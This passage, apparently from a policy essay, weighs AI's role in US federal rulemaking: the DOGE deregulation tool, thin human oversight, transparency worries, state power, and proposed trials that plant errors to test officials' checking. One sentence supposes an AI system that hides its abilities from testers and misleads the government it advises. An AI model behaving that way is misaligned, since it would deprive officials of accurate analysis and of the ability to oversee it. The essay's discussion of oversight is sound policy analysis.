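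Caputo's own history partly supports Broughel. Documents and comments moved online, but most agencies kept working much as before because changing a procedure threatened people who benefited from it. AI may be powerful enough to change those procedures, but agencies that fear lawsuits could just as easily use it to lengthen a 200-page explanation to 2,000 pages.

### Decisions that nobody can check

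The Trump administration has already proposed giving AI a large part in making rules. In 2025 its cost-cutting body, the Department of Government Efficiency, announced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". Aida's *Ticking the Boxes* reports the department's claim that the tool could help remove half of all federal regulations by automating the most laborious parts of the process. The department has since disbanded. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* describes a Transportation Department plan under which people would do little more than monitor AI systems interacting with each other. Staff feared they would be left "to proofread this machine product".

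Proofreading may not be enough. Vaintrob cites a study of government policies that require humans to oversee algorithms, which found that staff often could not do so. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the administration was also cutting the federal workforce while it turned to AI, leaving fewer experts to catch mistakes. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact AI systems in use lacked some of the information on risk controls that government rules require.

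Proper checking also takes time. If officials needed three months to verify the AI's work in the 24-month example, the total would rise from 11 months to 14. Under pressure, they might skip the checks to save those three months. Skipping them would be most dangerous when the decision is about AI itself, because a system that hides its abilities from testers could also mislead the government it advises.

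The campaign group Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking (Skerry 2026). Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, are more concerned that greater efficiency will reduce transparency. A complete ban would rule out uses whose results are easy to verify. A lawyer can check a model's finding that a draft rule conflicts with an existing law by looking up the law, but an official may have no independent way to check a finding that a new technology is safe.

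A faster government could also become too powerful. Stefan Torges, in work listed by Forethought, warns that governments will use advanced AI in the military, intelligence and policing, where legislatures can see the least. If AI replaces officials and soldiers, nobody may be left to refuse an unlawful order. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AI could either give a state excessive control over its citizens or leave it so much weaker than private groups that it loses its authority.

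### How to test it

A government could settle much of this argument with an experiment. It could take 60 routine rules of similar difficulty, randomly assign half of them to teams with AI tools, and record how long each stage took for all 60. Suppose an ordinary rule takes 24 months, with a typical variation of 8 months either way. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 4 months, so a fall from 24 months to 11 would be far too large to put down to chance. Reviewers who did not know which teams had used AI could judge the results, and researchers could later count how many rules survived in court.

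That trial would take at least two years, which is a long time to wait if Amodei or Cotra is right about the pace of AI. Researchers could run a quicker version on completed cases by giving officials the original evidence from old warnings, including false alarms, and asking them to recommend a response within a week. The researchers could also plant errors in the AI's analysis. Checking would be a real safeguard if officials caught 90 of 100 serious errors, but mostly a formality if they caught 30.

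Researchers could test Broughel's objection by changing the evidence in half of the cases so that a different response became correct. If AI helped officials notice the change and decide differently, Caputo would have good reason for hope. If officials instead used it to write a more polished defence of the same decision, Broughel would be right, and faster software would only speed up wrong decisions.
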